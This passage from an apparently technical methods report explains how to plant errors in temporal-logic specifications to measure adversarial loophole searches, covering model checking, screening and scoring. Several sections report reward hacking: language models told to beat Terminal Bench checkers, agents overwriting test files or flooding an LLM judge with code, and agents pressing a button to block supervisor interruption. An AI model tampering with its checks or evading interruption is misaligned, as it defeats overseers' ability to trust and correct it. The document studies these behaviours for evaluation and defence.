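| Wrong proposition or logical operator | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Unclear answer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
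| "Until" confused with a weaker version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, a missing "always" was more common than an extra one, and every question had at least one answer that omitted it. People rarely swapped one temporal operator for another. When they misused one, they had typically added it where it didn't belong.

The researchers' four "other missing constraint" errors were all of the same kind. For a light that is on in exactly one state, they wrote a formula like F(r ∧ X G ¬r), where r means the light is on. This formula only requires that there be a last state in which the light is on, so it accepts a light that flashes several times before then. One correct version is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r). Since F φ is equivalent to "true U φ", an operator that replaces the first ¬r with "true" produces this mistake.

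An experimenter who plants mainly swaps would probably overestimate how well a search handles a missing "always". Suppose the robot must stand still from an alarm until the end of the run, G(a → G s). Deleting the inner "always" gives G(a → s), and a witness has to stop while the alarm sounds and drive off afterwards. Swapping it for "eventually" gives G(a → F s), which accepts that run but also accepts a robot that ignores the alarm and stops once, much later. Since φ implies F φ, every witness for the deletion is also a witness for the swap, but not vice versa. A crude search that only tries runs where the robot ignores alarms could find the swap and miss the deletion. The exceptions are again changes under a negation or on the left of an implication.

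The percentages are not typical error rates for working specifiers. Greenman and colleagues kept the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings, the formulas were short, and participants could not use tools that check a formula's meaning. All the students took the same course at one university. The counts are more useful for showing which errors are common. A missing or extra "always" was the most common error among both students and researchers.

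Small edits reproduce only some of the mistakes people make. Jovanovic, Patwary and Sullivan, in *Refining Alloy-Based Mutation Operators to Reflect Common Mistakes*, examined 25,180 distinct faulty answers to Alloy exercises by master's students. They found that 11% could be repaired by applying one mutation operator. Ten new operators, based on common mistakes, raised this to 18%. Combinations of two of the original operators repaired 46%, 64% and 76% of the faulty answers to three sets of exercises.

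A single edit often fails to reproduce a real mistake. For example, students often write that one set is contained in another when they mean that the two overlap, and repairing this means changing two operators. Planting every possible pair of edits takes a lot of work, because the three sets of exercises produced between about 740 and 1,630 double mutants per answer. A random sample of pairs is more practical, but it would break the rule of one change per mutant, which Black and colleagues followed.

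### Mistakes language models make

Developers increasingly use language models to write specifications, so errors from student exercises may no longer be the best guide. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 written requirements to six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model translated each requirement five times, producing 450 formulas, of which about a quarter were wrong. The most common problems were a missing part of the requirement (32 cases), a badly formulated proposition (29), a formula that could be true when the requirement was violated (23) and a missing temporal operator (18). Only 6 cases involved misusing an operator.

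Omissions are therefore common here too. One requirement said that only the person who started a call may talk and that everyone else may only listen, and the models often formalised just one half. Another allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Many formulas had the implication reversed, so they stated when the override was permitted but did not forbid it under those conditions. These two requirements produced about 40% of all the wrong formulas, so the error counts depend heavily on them. Newer models have also replaced most of the six models.

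Other studies give a different picture:

- **Aerospace requirements.** Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found that GPT-4o, a much older model, translated only 49 of 112 requirements correctly, although it identified 98.5% of the basic propositions. In one example it dropped an "eventually", which tightened the formula by demanding an immediate response. In another it turned "unless" into a simple exception and lost an "until", which loosened it.
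- **A small specialised model.** Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a model for this task and classified 100 of its wrong formulas. Misplaced scope, such as a parenthesis in the wrong position, accounted for 41%, and confusion between similar temporal operators for 28%. Wrong, missing or invented propositions made up another 17%.
- **Signals and numbers.** *ReasonSTL* (2026) covers signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits. Of 75 wrong formulas by GPT-5.4, 40% contained an invented event, such as a signal crossing a threshold where the requirement only concerned being above it. Number or unit errors appeared in 35%, and confused signal names also in 35%.

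Scope errors and swaps were far more common in Quansah and Bonnah's sample than among Greenman and colleagues' participants. Quansah and Bonnah's model is small, and its training rewarded formulas that passed automatic checks, so its errors may not resemble those of a general-purpose model. Still, anyone measuring a search on model-written specifications should include misplaced parentheses, even though this type of error scored worst in the comparison by Black and colleagues. Specifications with measurements also need operators that alter thresholds and units, or replace a condition with the moment it begins. For example, if a robot must respond whenever an alarm is sounding, but the formula covers only the moment the alarm starts, the robot may satisfy the formula by stopping at that moment, then drive on while the alarm is still sounding.

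Quansah and Bonnah also checked whether each wrong formula was well formed, could be satisfied and ruled anything out. These checks caught 28% of the errors. Developers can run them on any draft before searching for loopholes, so an experimenter should drop planted errors that fail them. Otherwise, formulas that accept everything will give the search easy successes that would be rare on real drafts.

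### Setting the mix

The simplest plan is to plant the same number of errors for each operator. This gives each operator a similarly precise detection rate, which helps a developer improve the search. The unweighted average across operators is harder to interpret, because people don't make each kind of mistake equally often. Sampling at random from all possible mutants doesn't solve this, because operators that apply in more places contribute more mutants. In the cruise-control example of Black and colleagues, replacing variables and constants produced 405 of the 879 mutants.

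The alternative is to weight the operators by how often authors make each mistake. If the search exposes a share rᵢ of the errors of type i, and that type makes up a share wᵢ of real errors, the weighted detection rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a search exposes 50% of errors that omit "always", 80% of errors that refer to the wrong step, and 95% of errors that use the wrong proposition or logical operator. The unweighted average is 75%. If we use Greenman and colleagues' round 2 counts of 47, 11 and 9 as rough weights, the average is about 61%.

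Planting equal numbers of each type of error gives a usable detection rate for every type. The experimenter can then weight the same results by how often people make each type of error, and separately by how often language models do. Even rare types need enough planted errors for a precise estimate. With 30 errors of one type and a detection rate near 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The weights should cover only errors that open loopholes, so a common mistake that only tightens specifications should get no weight.

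An experimenter can use data on students' repairs to decide how often to plant each kind of error, but each repair has to be reversed. If a student fixed a formula by inserting an operator, the error was leaving it out. In Jovanovic and colleagues' data, inserting a one-place operator accounted for 16.2% of successful repairs, and deleting one for 2.0%. To imitate these students, an experimenter should therefore delete such operators about eight times as often as insert them. The figures are only a rough guide for temporal formulas, because they cover Alloy's operators for sets as well as for time.

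Lists of observed mistakes can also suggest new operators. The catalogue in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which draws partly on a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, includes wrong connectives, reversed implications, wrong scope and missing premises. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) checks how many recorded mistakes a set of hand-picked rules can reproduce. For one group of statements built with "and", the rules explained 62 of 64 mistakes. An experimenter can use such a check to find obvious gaps in an operator set before planting any errors.

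A language model can also draft the errors. The experimenter gives it the reference specification and several real mistakes, and asks for a version of the specification with a similar mistake. This can produce errors that need several edits, which simple rules rarely produce. Hill describes a related study in which Delcourt and colleagues planted errors in software diagrams using five rule-based operators and six that relied on a language model. But the experimenter doesn't know how closely the model's errors match the mistakes that authors make. The model may produce mostly obvious errors, or repeat the examples with different names.

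For specifications that a model will write, the experimenter can collect the model's own mistakes instead. The model translates the same requirements many times, and a computer keeps the formulas that differ in meaning from the reference. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of single attempts in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, so collecting 100 wrong formulas at that rate would take about 600 attempts. Many would repeat the same mistake, and the experimenter should group those before counting. The frequencies of these indigenous (unplanted) errors can be used to weight the planted set. If the same model also runs the search, it may overlook the misunderstandings that caused its mistakes, so the experimenter should also report results for a different model.

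## Removing planted errors that open no loophole

Some planted errors leave the meaning of a specification unchanged or only make it stricter. These errors create no loophole for a search to find, so the experimenter has to test each changed specification and remove those with no new loophole before calculating the detection rate.

Let φ be the reference specification, μ the changed version and B the set of feasible behaviours, meaning everything the system could do in its environment. The planted error belongs in the denominator of the detection rate only if

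some behaviour in B satisfies μ and violates φ.

Any such behaviour is a witness, and one is enough, however unlikely. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) sets a similar condition for faults planted in scientific software. A fault counts only if the changed program violates the chosen property on some admissible input. The program must also still compile and finish, so that a crash can't reveal the fault.

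### One clause over three steps

The delivery robot's alarm clause, G(a → F s), requires the robot to stop at or after every alarm. We can check this clause by hand over a run of three steps. At each step the alarm either sounds or doesn't, and the robot either stands still or moves, which gives four combinations per step and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 traces. We assume for now that all of them are feasible.

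A trace violates the clause if an alarm sounds after the robot's last stop. The traces that satisfy it are therefore easy to count by when the last stop occurs:

- At step 3, there are 32 traces, because the stop answers every alarm.
- At step 2, there are 8, because step 3 must be free of alarms.
- At step 1, there are 2, because steps 2 and 3 must both be free of alarms.
- If the robot never stops, there is 1, the trace without any alarm.

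So 43 traces satisfy the clause and 21 violate it. The table shows what four planted errors do to these numbers.

| Planted error | Changed clause | Traces accepted | Loopholes | Correct traces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | a → F s | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| Clause deleted | none | 64 | 21 | 0 |
| Inverted implication | G(F s → a) | 20 | 12 | 35 |
| "And" for "implies" | G(a ∧ F s) | 4 | 0 | 39 |

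Without "always", the clause covers only an alarm at step 1, so it rejects just the four traces in which that alarm sounds and the robot never stops. One of its 17 loopholes is a trace in which the first alarm sounds at step 2 and the robot keeps driving.

The inverted clause requires an alarm at every step up to the robot's last stop. It rejects most correct traces, but it accepts all eight traces in which the robot never stops, and seven of those contain an alarm. The version with "and" requires an alarm at every step and a stop at step 3. Only four traces satisfy it, and all four also satisfy the original clause, so this error opens no loophole.

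These results depend on the environment. If the alarm can sound only at the first step, perhaps because the building tests it when the robot starts work, only 16 traces are feasible. The original clause rejects only one, in which the alarm sounds and the robot never stops. Without "always", the clause still rejects only that trace, so removing the word no longer opens a loophole. Deleting the clause or inverting the implication still opens one, because either change allows that trace.

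### How a model checker decides

Listing every trace soon becomes impractical, since the same clause has more than a million traces over ten steps. A model checker avoids the list by keeping track only of what matters for the verdict. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, describe the standard method for checking that every behaviour of a system satisfies a formula. The model checker builds one automaton for the system and another for the negated formula, then looks for a run that both accept. The loophole test adds a third automaton:

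1. The experimenter models the environment as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. Each path through the model is a feasible run.
2. The model checker translates μ into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the run satisfies μ.
3. It translates ¬φ in the same way, which gives an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the reference.
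4. It combines all three. A combined state records the current state of the environment and of both automata, and all of them advance together.
5. It explores the combined states that can be reached from the start. If the run can end in a state where both automata accept, the path to that state is a witness. If the model checker has explored every reachable state and found no such ending, the planted error opens no loophole.

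For the alarm clause, the automaton for ¬φ needs to track only whether an alarm is pending, meaning that the robot has not stopped since it sounded. It accepts if an alarm is pending when the run ends. The automaton for the version without "always" tracks only an alarm at step 1, and accepts if no such alarm is pending at the end. If the first alarm sounds at step 2 and the robot drives on to the end, both automata accept, so the run is a witness.

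If alarms can sound only at step 1, the two automata always store the same information. No combined state has an alarm waiting in one automaton but not the other, so the search ends without finding a witness. This argument holds for runs of any length.

In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the environment model. Esparza and colleagues still regard the model as the main obstacle in practice, because it is usually much larger than the formula and the exponential growth rarely appears. Their chapter covers infinite runs, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that checking finite traces belongs to the same complexity class. A reward machine is already an automaton, so it doesn't need to be translated into one.

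Checking programs are harder to compare, and testers mostly rely on heuristics and partial methods, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) explains. The experimenter can still get an exact answer by limiting the cases to a finite set, such as all databases with at most three records, and trying each one, but the answer holds only within that limit.

### Large and continuous environments

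A robot with a continuous position has infinitely many possible states, and a realistic office simulation may have too many to explore. Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat (2009), in *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, mention another problem from their work on space missions, where a system's model may be in a language that is hard to translate for a model checker. In such cases the experimenter has to approximate.

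One option is to simplify the environment, for example by dividing the floor into squares. If the simplified model includes every move the real robot can make, failing to find a witness proves that no loophole exists. But a witness in the simplified model may combine moves the real robot can't make one after another, so the experimenter has to replay it in the full simulation.

The other option is to sample runs. Finding a witness proves that a loophole exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the specification has no loophole. If 3,000 independent random runs contain no witness, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about one random run in 1,000 is a witness. A search that steers towards rare behaviour might still find one. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, likewise notes that moving from small finite environments to continuous ones would turn exact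 results into statistical claims.

Devroey and colleagues measured how much sampling can reduce accuracy. They compared an exact equivalence check with simulation on 12 models of up to 15,000 states and 4,710 mutants. In one of their two settings, simulation was up to 1,000 times faster on models with more than 300 states. On average, though, it labelled about 8% of the non-equivalent mutants as equivalent.

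When sampling wrongly discards planted errors that do open loopholes, it inflates the search's measured detection rate. The loopholes these errors open tend to be hard to find, so the adversarial search would probably miss many of them too. Suppose 100 planted errors open loopholes and the search exposes 60 of them. If sampling discards 8 errors that the search would have missed, the measured rate rises from 60% to about 65% (60 of 92).

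An experimenter who can't settle every case should therefore report the detection rate as a range. Suppose the screen confirms that 80 planted errors open loopholes and can't decide about 20 more. The search finds witnesses for 56 of the confirmed errors and for 4 of the undecided ones, which confirms those 4. If the other 16 undecided errors all open loopholes, the detection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. If none do, it is 60 out of 84, or 71%.

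### Equivalent, tightening and duplicate errors

When the model checker finds no loophole, a reverse check shows why by looking for a feasible run that satisfies φ and violates μ. If one exists, the planted error only tightens the specification; otherwise, both versions accept the same feasible runs. The experimenter can then repeat both checks with every trace allowed to see whether the formulas are logically equivalent or equivalent only in this environment.

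**Equivalent in logic.** Some changes to a formula make no difference in any environment. Inserting a second "eventually" into F d gives F F d, which means the same thing. Deleting a redundant part also leaves the meaning unchanged. Greenman and colleagues mention one case of redundancy in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which for the robot would be (¬d U p) ∧ F p. The "until" part already requires the robot to pick up the parcel at some point, so F p adds nothing.

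Some planted errors change a formula's meaning on infinite traces but not on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G s and G F s are equivalent on finite traces, so swapping them has no effect. A model checker built for infinite traces could wrongly keep this planted error, so for specifications over finite traces the experimenter has to use the finite-trace version of the logic.

Redundancy can also spread over several clauses. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give an example equivalent to G(a → F s) ∧ G(¬a → F s) in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. Together the two clauses require a stop after every step, with or without an alarm, so the formula means G F s. Replacing a with h in both clauses doesn't change the formula's meaning, but replacing it in only the first opens a loophole, because the formula then accepts a run that ends with an alarm while the robot is moving outside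 the hazard zone.

Some planted errors leave the specification equivalent to the original only in the current environment. The missing "always" is one of these when alarms can sound only at step 1, but it opens a loophole if the building later allows alarms at any time. The experimenter should therefore keep such errors and retest them whenever the environment changes.

Some planted errors only tighten the specification, such as writing "and" for "implies". Fisman and colleagues use mutants that are never looser than the original to find parts of a formula that have no effect. Those mutants would be useless here because they open no loophole, but the experimenter can use the same check to find redundant parts of the reference before planting anything.

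Two planted errors are **duplicates** if their specifications accept the same feasible runs. For example, take G ¬h, which requires the robot to always stay outside the hazard zone. Adding "eventually" inside or outside the "always" gives G F ¬h or F G ¬h. On finite traces, both require only that the robot end its run outside the zone, so they open the same loopholes. Duplicates are also common in program mutation. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites a study by Papadakis and colleagues in which 21% of all mutants were duplicates that compiler optimisation could reveal.

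Comparing every pair of 100 planted errors means checking nearly 5,000 pairs. The experimenter can reduce this number by first running all the changed specifications on the same few thousand traces, then comparing only those with identical verdicts on every trace. A search that reads the text of a formula may work better on one wording than another, so choosing at random which duplicate to keep is safest. If different operators produced the duplicates, the result should count towards each operator's detection rate.

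### The effect on the detection rate

Suppose an experimenter plants 190 errors, of which 120 open distinct loopholes, 50 only tighten the specification and 20 change nothing. A search that finds 84 of the 120 loopholes has a detection rate of 70%. If all 190 errors stay in the denominator, the rate falls to 44%, and even a search that found every loophole would score only 63%.

Duplicates can raise or lower the rate. If a search exposes six of ten distinct errors, the rate is 60%. If one of the exposed errors appears in five versions, the rate rises to 10 out of 14, or 71%. If one of the missed errors appears in five versions instead, the rate falls to 6 out of 14, or 43%.

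Research on fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, suggests that unusable errors matter less when comparing tools than when scoring one alone. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) reports estimates that between 10% and 40% of program mutants are equivalent to the original, which makes an absolute score unreliable. But both it and *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argue that comparisons between fuzzers are less affected, because they depend only on the relative number of kills. A manual check in the second paper found that only 11 of 100 randomly chosen stubborn mutants were equivalent.

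The same holds for two searches on the same set of planted errors. If one exposes 84 errors and the other 42, the first has found twice as many whatever the denominator is. Comparing operators does require screening, because some produce far more unusable errors than others. Without it, an operator that replaces "implies" with "and" would score close to zero with any search, and a developer might waste weeks trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. Estimating how many loopholes remain in a draft also requires screening, because the estimate depends on the absolute rate.

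### Clauses that hold because nothing triggers them

A clause holds vacuously when the situation it covers never arises. Pecheur and colleagues give the example of a rule that a Mars rover must have all its instruments stored whenever it is moving. A rover that never moves obeys this rule even if it never stores its instruments.

To test whether one run depends on part of a clause, Bacchiani replaces that part with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In G(a → F s), replacing s with "false" treats the robot as never stopping, so the clause becomes G ¬a, "the alarm never sounds". A run that still satisfies the formula doesn't depend on the stop. In the three-step example, 8 of the 43 traces that satisfy the original clause also satisfy G ¬a, and the other 35 depend on the robot's stopping.

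If no feasible run contains an alarm, no behaviour can violate the alarm clause, so changing or deleting that clause alone can't open a loophole. The experimenter should drop all such errors. The clause isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify systems don't regard every vacuity as a problem. An owner may want the alarm clause in case someone installs an alarm later.

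Vacuity checking has become a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but hand-written checks on the work of AI agents have no equivalent. An experimenter who deletes rejection statements from such a check can at least record which statements ever reject anything. A statement that rejects nothing in any recorded run may be unreachable, or the runs may not have been varied enough, so the experimenter still has to examine it more closely.

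It matters whether the environment rules out the trigger or the agent merely avoids it. Bacchiani's main example is FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a third requirement, so that the specification has the same form as the delivery robot's:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

An agent that enters an activation square must later visit a reset square. One successful eight-move route visits both squares, and another avoids the activation square. Bacchiani trained 50 agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula, and 44 of them relied less on the reset rule than comparable agents did.

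Deleting the reset rule opens a loophole, even if no trained agent uses it, because an agent can then enter the activation square and go on to the goal without a reset. An experimenter who watched only agents that avoid the square might conclude that the rule has no effect and discard every error planted in it. The loophole test therefore has to cover all feasible behaviours, not just those of trained agents.

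### How many changes survive in published specifications

Bacchiani also screened 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a method for training agents on temporal-logic tasks, and 24 were tasks written as reward machines. Together they contained 4,526 subformula occurrences, counting each place where a part of a formula appears. For each occurrence, Bacchiani considered a version of the specification with that occurrence replaced by "true" or "false", whichever could only loosen the formula.

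Bacchiani's method rejects a version if it reduces the whole formula to a constant, coincides with the version made from another occurrence, or is equivalent to the original in the environment. For the published specifications, Bacchiani examined only the formulas and trained no agents. The screen flagged 3,482 occurrences because their versions coincided with another's and 1,297 as necessary to the formula as a whole, with some flagged for both reasons. 631 occurrences (14%) passed every check, none of them from the three DeepLTL files.

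Bacchiani built the screen to help test whether a clause influenced training, so its results do not show that 86% of planted errors are useless for measuring a search. The obvious experiment is to weaken the clause, retrain the agent and compare the results, and the screen removes changes that would make this comparison meaningless. The screen also considered only replacements by constants, which are a small part of the operators an experimenter might use.

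Coinciding changes would also need different treatment. In G(a → F s), replacing a with "false", s with "true" or the whole implication with "true" removes the requirement. These versions are duplicates, but together they still make one good planted error. Changing an occurrence that the formula as a whole needs can be useful too. Replacing d with "true" in the robot's F d lets it stay parked all day, which is about as serious as a loophole can be. The audit does show that simple changes to real specifications often produce the same result, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that 4,526 edits are 4,526 separate tests.

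### Why a trained agent may not show the loophole

Training an agent on the loosened specification and seeing whether it cheats can fail to reveal a loophole, and a theorem Bacchiani proved explains why. Suppose the agent gets a reward at the end of a run exactly when the run satisfies the specification, and μ is looser than φ, so every run that satisfies φ also satisfies μ. If a policy (a rule for choosing actions) satisfies φ with certainty, it also satisfies μ with certainty. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal for both.

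Suppose the delivery robot has a safe route that always works, and the experimenter deletes G ¬h. The short cut through the hazard zone now earns the full reward, but so does the safe route. Training does not favor the short cut, so the robot may settle on either route. The loophole exists even if the robot takes the safe route in every run.

Developers often add small rewards for progress because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. The theorem also covers one common form of these rewards, in which the environment assigns a value to each situation and the agent receives the change in that value at each step. Over a run, the intermediate values cancel out, leaving only the first and last. In Bacchiani's version, the final value depends only on whether the run satisfies the specification. The expected total is therefore c + kP, where P is the probability of satisfying the specification,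 c is the same for every policy and k is positive. The policies with the highest P still have the highest expected total, so the extra rewards can speed up learning but don't make the loophole more attractive.

The theorem no longer applies if the honest policy sometimes fails. If the safe route works 90% of the time and the short cut always works, the loosened specification rewards the short cut more. A time penalty would have a similar effect if the short cut is faster. Bacchiani's results include an environment where honest behaviour can't always succeed, called Safe Interruptibility, in which the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. Without pressing the button, no policy can reach the goal more than half the time. Agents trained on the environment's own reward, which omits the rule against pressing the button, pressed it in 47 of 50 training runs.

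The experimenter can instead train an agent to look for a loophole by rewarding only runs that satisfy μ and violate φ. The safe route then earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to look for a witness. A control experiment by Bacchiani supports using conflicting objectives. In FrozenLake, one group of agents had to visit the activation square and another had to avoid it. With 50 training runs per group, every agent learned its objective and the two groups behaved very differently. Rewarding only witnesses is suitable for screening planted errors, because the experimenter knows the reference, but the search under test still has to work without it.

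## Running the search and scoring what it finds

After the screening, each changed specification contains one planted error that opens a loophole, and the experimenter usually has a witness for it. The adversarial search must then find its own witness. The detection rate depends on how good the search is, what information it gets, how long it runs and what the experimenter counts as a find.

### What information the search gets

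The search gets the changed specification and a copy of the environment. It must not get the reference specification, the list of mutation operators or any sign of which part changed. Leaks are easy to overlook. If the experimenter deletes a rejection statement from a checking program but leaves the comment above it, the comment reveals the error. Version histories can also leak answers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* mentions agents that used the history of the code to retrieve answers to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

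A search also needs information about what the specification's author wanted, because the formula F d ∧ G(a → F s) doesn't show that the hazard zone is off limits. A language-model agent can read a plain description of the task, ideally like one that would accompany a real draft. If the description lists every requirement, the agent can easily find a missing clause by comparing the list with the formula line by line. A search that works only with numbers can't use a description. It can generate varied runs that satisfy the changed specification, but a person or another program has to judge them.

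An experiment in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* shows how much such information matters. Three language models attacked the checking programs of 102 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, three times per task. They were instructed to earn the reward without doing the task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No further help | Known exploits described | Checker's source code visible |
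|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

Gemini's success rate rose from 23% to 83% when it could read the source code. If developers plan to give the search the full text of a draft, the experimenter should give it the full text of the changed specifications too.

Agents can also attack the grading machinery, for example by overwriting test files. In the same study, Claude Opus 5's success rate without further help fell from 70% to 30% when the checkers were moved to a separate environment that received only the agent's finished work. Tampering would distort a measurement with planted errors, because a run that disables the changed checker appears to satisfy it but fails the reference. The run then counts as finding the planted error, even though the search did not detect it.

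### Budget, attempts and submissions

The experimenter should fix the budget before the first search, because continuing until the search succeeds inflates the detection rate. The budget may be a number of simulations, an amount of computing time or a sum of money, but it should be similar for every search in a comparison. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used benchmarks from a competition that allows 1,500 simulations per attempt, but stopped their own search after 100 to save money. They note that this may understate its success rate compared with the other tools.

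A small trial can show whether the time limit is long enough. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, four fuzzers had one hour for each group of planted errors that an earlier phase had not exposed. To check this limit, Görz and colleagues ran the fuzzers for 24 hours on 690 errors that had still not been exposed, and found only three of them.

Most searches involve chance, so the experimenter should repeat each one with several random seeds and report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of planted errors that at least one attempt exposes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of its attempts on Terminal Bench without further help, but beat 87% of the checkers at least once in three attempts. The lower figure is the better guide for developers who will run the search once on their draft, and the higher one for those who will run it three times.

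The main detection rate should also count only the behaviours a search submits, with a limit that a person could realistically review, such as ten per specification. With a reference, a computer can sort through 10,000 runs and pick out the witnesses, but a draft has no reference, so a person would have to read them all. The experimenter can also record when a search produced a witness but didn't submit it, to distinguish poor selection from poor exploration.

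### Scoring a find

A submitted behaviour counts as a find if it passes three checks:

1. The experimenter restores the starting state and replays the behaviour, to confirm that it is feasible.
2. A clean copy of the changed specification accepts it.
3. A clean copy of the reference specification rejects it.

Several witnesses for the same planted error count as one find. Scoring uses clean copies because the search may have tampered with its own. Görz and colleagues took a similar precaution. When a fuzzer reported a crash, they reran the input on fresh builds of the original and changed programs. They counted the error as exposed only if the original ended normally and the changed program ended differently. Otherwise, a fuzzer could have earned a perfect score by reporting a crash every time.

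The experimenter should test the scoring before using it. The witnesses from the screening should all count as finds, and correct runs should not. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar test of its checker, in which the developers altered correct actions in ways that should either keep them correct or make them wrong. The checker relied partly on a language model, and an agent in training learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the model to accept wrong work. Scoring against a formal reference is harder to exploit in this way.

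It also helps to count submissions that the checker can't read. Ray ran 80 faulty requests to software tools through an existing validator, which rejected all 80 because it couldn't parse any of them. This result doesn't show whether the validator would catch a faulty request in the right format.

#### Why the judge must not depend on the changed specification

A witness satisfies the changed specification by definition. If the judge treats that specification as the statement of intent, it accepts every witness, and the detection rate is zero however good the search is. This can happen unnoticed if a language-model judge takes the task description from the changed specification, or if the two checking programs share a function that contains the planted error.

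Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of such a mistake in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path an aircraft flies while it waits. The width should be within 6% of twice the turning radius. A planted error lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty code.

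Canedo then based the expected width on published flight procedures, and the tests caught 8 more of 46 planted errors. In another part of the simulator, Canedo changed a sound test so that it depended on the code it was checking, and the tests no longer caught 4 of 19 planted errors. Canedo predicted each result beforehand, but all the data come from one system and one author.

#### A changed output and a violation that matters

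A planted error may change a system's behaviour without causing any harm the specification forbids. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, therefore count an error as exposed only if some test makes the faulty system violate a chosen safety property that the original system satisfies on the same test. They planted errors in models of a car's automatic transmission and an aircraft's elevator control. The transmission's property limits vehicle and engine speed.

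The experiments used two kinds of tests. Varied random tests were generated without regard to the property, while falsification tests were meant to make each faulty system violate it. The table covers the errors that at least one test could expose.

| System | Tests | Output changed | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, 47 errors | Varied random | 47 (100%) | 25 (53%) |
| Transmission, 47 errors | Falsification | 46 (98%) | 27 (57%) |
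| Elevator, 83 errors | Varied random | 74 (89%) | 39 (47%) |
| Elevator, 83 errors | Falsification | 70 (84%) | 35 (42%) |

Bartocci and colleagues altered the system and kept the specification fixed. Almost any test changed the output, but only about half of the errors led to a violation. A similar distinction applies to scoring when the errors are planted in the specification instead. A run is a witness only if the changed specification accepts it and the reference rejects it. It isn't enough for the run to look odd or to score a little higher under the changed specification than under the reference.

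#### Unchanged specifications as a control

The experimenter should mix unlabelled, unchanged copies of the reference specification in with the changed versions. No behaviour can both satisfy and violate the same specification, so the scoring should register no finds on these copies. If it registers any, an agent may have tampered with its checker, or the checker may give different verdicts on the same run.

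The unchanged copies also reveal false alarms, if the search can report that it found nothing. An agent that claims to find a loophole in 15 of 20 unchanged specifications would give a draft's author too many false leads, even if its detection rate is high. A person should read a sample of the alarms, because some may point to errors that were already in the reference.

Ray's experiment includes such a control. The search found no exploits in 100 trials per task type when run against the stricter checkers. However, those checkers had already rejected every wrong answer in Ray's generated test cases, so a search limited to similar answers was unlikely to raise a false alarm.

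### Several planted errors in one specification

Planting several errors in one specification saves time, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose the experimenter deletes both the hazard clause and the alarm clause from the robot's specification, leaving only F d. A robot that ignores an alarm, drives through the hazard zone and delivers its parcel satisfies F d and violates the reference. This run would violate the specification if either clause were restored, so it doesn't show which error the search could have found by itself.

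One error can also hide another, which testers call masking. Suppose the experimenter deletes the hazard clause and also changes the alarm clause to G(a ∧ F s), which requires an alarm at every step. If no feasible run sounds the alarm that often, none satisfies the changed specification, so the short cut through the hazard zone is no longer a loophole and even a perfect search would miss it. *Mutation Analysis* describes masking as very unlikely in programs because of the coupling effect. This is less reassuring for a short formula, because every clause applies to the same run.

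Ray's checkers illustrate the difficulty because each faulty one contains several bugs. The arithmetic checker accepted the first number anywhere in an answer, didn't require a marked final answer, ignored contradictions and allowed nearby values. When Ray repaired it step by step, requiring a marked final answer cut accepted wrong answers from 100 of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictions then removed none, and comparing numbers exactly removed all 28. So we can't tell from an exploit of the original checker whether the search could have exploited the contradiction bug alone.

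If searching for each error separately would take too long, the experimenter can group errors that are unlikely to interact. Görz and colleagues combined 141,278 planted errors into 37,146 groups. They grouped errors that earlier inputs had reached only if no single input had reached two of them, and put errors that no input had reached into random groups of 100. When a fuzzer exposed an error in a group, they identified it and restarted the search for the others.

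A checking program with separate code for payments and calendar entries could also have an error planted in each part at the same time, because few runs use both. A three-clause formula can rarely be divided this way, so planting one error at a time is safer.

### What a miss means for different kinds of search

**Random sampling.** If random sampling misses a planted error, that suggests witnesses are rare among random runs. Every measurement should include this baseline, because some planted errors are very easy to expose. In the 64-trace example, ten random traces expose the missing "always" about 95% of the time. A sophisticated search can do only slightly better, so errors like this can't distinguish good searches from poor ones.

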